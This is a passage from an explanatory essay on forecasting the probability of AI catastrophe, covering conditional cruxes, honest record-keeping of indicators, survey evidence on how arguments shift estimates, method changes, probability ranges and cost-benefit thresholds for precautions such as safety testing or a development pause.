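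Existing research gives little guidance on combining cruxes. In the 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues, participants were asked for the probability of catastrophe if one question resolved positively. The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) *adversarial-collab*, which contains the study's data, likewise describes conditional forecasts on each crux. The project doesn't seem to have collected forecasts conditional on several cruxes at once, although a few cruxes, such as the pair of escalating disasters, combined two events. Seven superforecasters did consider 16 combinations for FRI's conditional trees project, but the group included no concerned experts. Nobody can therefore calculate from the 2023 data how worried either group would be after three or four of its cruxes came true. Multiplying the separate answers would assume that the cruxes are independent, which needs checking.

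### Keeping the record honest

#### Redefining an indicator

Suppose the incident causes $900 million in losses, or an employee gave the system a password without saying what it was for. Ana will be tempted to count the incident anyway, and Nora to call it a human error. In the alarming future, a ruling of "no" on this question alone would leave Ana's estimate at 44% instead of 70%.

It is a sign of trouble if the wording someone uses at the review differs from the wording in the first version of the table. If the original rule turns out to be bad, she can replace it, but the new rule should apply only to events after the change. She should also record the near miss in words. A $900 million theft is obviously informative, but she should openly estimate its ratio as new evidence instead of changing the old question to fit it.

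#### Counting only bad news

A deadline that passes without an incident usually doesn't make headlines, so someone who opens her table only after bad news will miss most of the reassuring answers. In the reassuring future, Ana would raise her estimate to 24% if she counted only the agents' year-long projects, but she would lower it to 4.7% if she counted all the evidence.

This is why the review dates have to be fixed. A long series of rises should make her check whether she has left out any good news, though it doesn't prove bias, because the news may have been bad each time. Optimists can make the opposite mistake by treating every contained accident as proof that the system works.

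#### Moving because other people moved

Another person's change of mind can be good evidence. In the 2023 study, the most informative crux for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried. The second most informative for the concerned group was whether alignment researchers would change their minds, though the median sceptic considered this completely uninformative. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated such changes as a sign that something important had happened by 2030, rather than planning to copy their peers.

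But if Ana has already counted the billion-dollar incident, she shouldn't also count five friends who became more worried because of it. Their opinions are useful if they have seen something she hasn't, such as the system's logs, or if they can point to a mistake in her reasoning. If an entry in her record gives no reason except that respected people now say 40%, she should ask them why before changing her number.

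The economist Robert Aumann proved that two rational people can't disagree if they start from identical beliefs and have common knowledge of each other's current estimates and rationality. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that the assumption of identical starting beliefs is especially doubtful in practice. Nora and Ana start from very different beliefs, so Nora doesn't have to move her estimate halfway to Ana's, but she does have a reason to find out what Ana knows.

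#### An evening of arguments

People can also change their estimates a lot when nothing new has happened in AI. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked more questions. Soares and Kestin report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

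About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same questions before and after. They estimated the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded, choosing from seven ranges. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Afterwards, 29 people chose a higher range, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

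| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Familiarity had no significant correlation with people's estimates before the event. Newcomers may have been right to change their estimates, since good arguments can show them something they had overlooked, and the more experienced people had presumably already considered those arguments. But the audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title, and could have guessed which way it would shift their estimates. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may also have felt pressure to give higher answers, although the survey was anonymous. They didn't report whether the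 changes lasted.

Their paper gives a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the hypothesis that people were more likely to raise their answers than to lower them, compared with the hypothesis that both directions were equally likely. The ratio is strong evidence that the event changed people's answers, but a careless reader could mistake it for evidence that AI is dangerous, which it is not.

A forecaster who hears a persuasive argument should record it separately from the indicators, note which probability it changes, and reconsider it after a month. She should then correct the starting estimate too, because an argument that is sound now was also sound in 2026.

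#### Changing the method

Liam Robins, a mathematics student, published a p(doom) of 3.38% in 2025 and 17.42% a year later. Most of the increase came from a change in how he calculated the estimate, rather than from the alarming events of 2026.

He had started by giving probabilities to a series of claims, such as that AGI won't arrive soon or that developers could stop a misaligned system. Together they implied a 37.5% chance of doom. This seemed far too high to him, so he multiplied it by 0.75 because earlier prophecies of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters weren't very worried, and by 0.6 because AI developers and officials didn't seem very worried either.

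In 2026 his answers to the same claims implied 42.2%. He now thought that the first and third adjustments were mistakes, and replaced the second with a weighted average. His own figure got 40% of the weight, and the other 60% went to the superforecasters' 0.88% for an AI catastrophe by 2050. Because he published his working, we can apply each method to each year's answers:

| | His 2025 answers | His 2026 answers |
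|---|---|---|
| 2025 method | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| 2026 method | 15.5% | 17.4% |

His changed answers to the claims account for less than half a point under the old method and about two points under the new one. This doesn't fully separate new evidence from changes in method, since he dropped the third adjustment partly because AI developers had begun to warn publicly about the danger. But he says most of the increase came from the model.

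The new method may well be better. The old one multiplied probabilities by factors that should have multiplied odds, and the correct calculation would have given 5.1% in 2025. But the new one depends heavily on judgement, as he admits. Keeping the 60% weight but averaging the logarithms of the odds, another common way to combine forecasts, would give 4.9% instead of 17.4%, a bigger difference than everything he learned about AI that year made.

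Anyone who changes her method should recalculate her old estimate with the new method, as in the table. She can then report two changes, from 3.4% to 15.5% because of the method and from 15.5% to 17.4% because of the year's evidence.

Robins had also changed his estimate once before. In *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, Shapira describes him going from 3% to 8% during a recorded debate, released in July 2025. But when Robins reviewed his estimate in 2026, he measured the change from 3.38%. The 8% seems not to have lasted, which is a good reason to wait before recording an estimate reached mid-debate.

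### When a range is better than a number

Ana needs a single number to do the multiplication, but her ratios are guesses, so she shouldn't necessarily present the result as a single number. If every indicator in the table were half as strong as she thought, meaning that each ratio should be replaced by its square root, she would end at 40% instead of 70% in the alarming future, and at 9% instead of 5% in the reassuring one. For the alarming future, a range of 40% to 70% describes what she knows better than 70.1% does.

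A range is also useful when the starting estimate is unstable. If Ana's estimate varies between 10% and 35% from day to day, the full-strength ratios move it to 51–83% in the alarming future and 2–10% in the reassuring one. These ranges don't overlap, so the evidence matters more than where in the original range she started in 2026. If they overlapped heavily, she would know that her indicators were too weak to resolve much of her uncertainty.

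Sceptics need to think about a different kind of uncertainty, the chance that their whole argument is wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) splits the probability of a disaster into two parts:

**P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)**

Suppose Nora thinks the risk is 0.2% if her reasons for optimism are sound and 8% if they aren't, and she sees a 10% chance that they aren't. Her estimate is then 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 8%, or about 1%, and about four fifths of it comes from the possibility that she is wrong. She would tell people much more by reporting "0.2% if I'm right, 8% if I'm wrong" than by reporting "1%", and she would show them which of her reasons deserve checking.

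*Probing the Improbable* applies this to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. Even if the chance of a flaw in its safety argument were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% for the risk to be worth taking. Experts had already missed a significant flaw in the safety case for an earlier collider. P(doom) estimates concern systems that are much less well understood, so someone who estimates 0.01% should explain why her reasoning is so unlikely to be flawed.

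A wide enough range can never be wrong. An estimate of "between 1% and 80%" would stay the same in both futures. Ana should therefore record a single number for updating and scoring, and use the range when she explains her estimate to others.

### Acting on a threshold

Ana and Nora can agree on what to do without agreeing on p(doom). A precaution is worth its cost if p(doom), multiplied by the share of the risk it removes and by the loss a catastrophe would cause, exceeds that cost. Suppose independent safety testing would remove a tenth of the risk and cost 0.01% as much as the catastrophe. Testing would then be worthwhile for anyone whose p(doom) is above 0.1%. Nora at 1% and Ana at 20% should both support it, and Nora should still support it at the end of the reassuring future, when her estimate has fallen to 0.2%.

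One sceptic in the 2023 study similarly argued that a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policy response, because "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". Choosing a broader event can also bring people's estimates closer together. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the chance that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or very low human wellbeing within the next thousand years, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.

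A threshold can be useful even when the probabilities are rough. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned about the launch without large statistical trials to support them. But a threshold of 0.1% won't persuade someone who thinks the true figure is one in a million.

Thresholds also don't settle arguments about expensive measures. Suppose a long pause in AI development would remove the same tenth of the risk but cost 0.5% as much as the catastrophe, so it is worthwhile only if the risk is above 5%. In 2026 Ana should want the pause and Nora shouldn't. By the end of the alarming future, Ana's estimate is 70% and Nora's is 8.7%, so both should want it. By the end of the reassuring one, their estimates are 4.7% and 0.2%, so neither should. They would agree about the pause in either case, even though Ana's odds would still be 25 times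 Nora's.

That agreement depends on how strong the indicators are. If they are only half as strong, Nora's estimate ends at 2.6% in the alarming future and she still opposes the pause, while Ana's ends at 9% in the reassuring one and she still wants it. The case for independent testing would not change, because both estimates would stay above 0.1% in either future.
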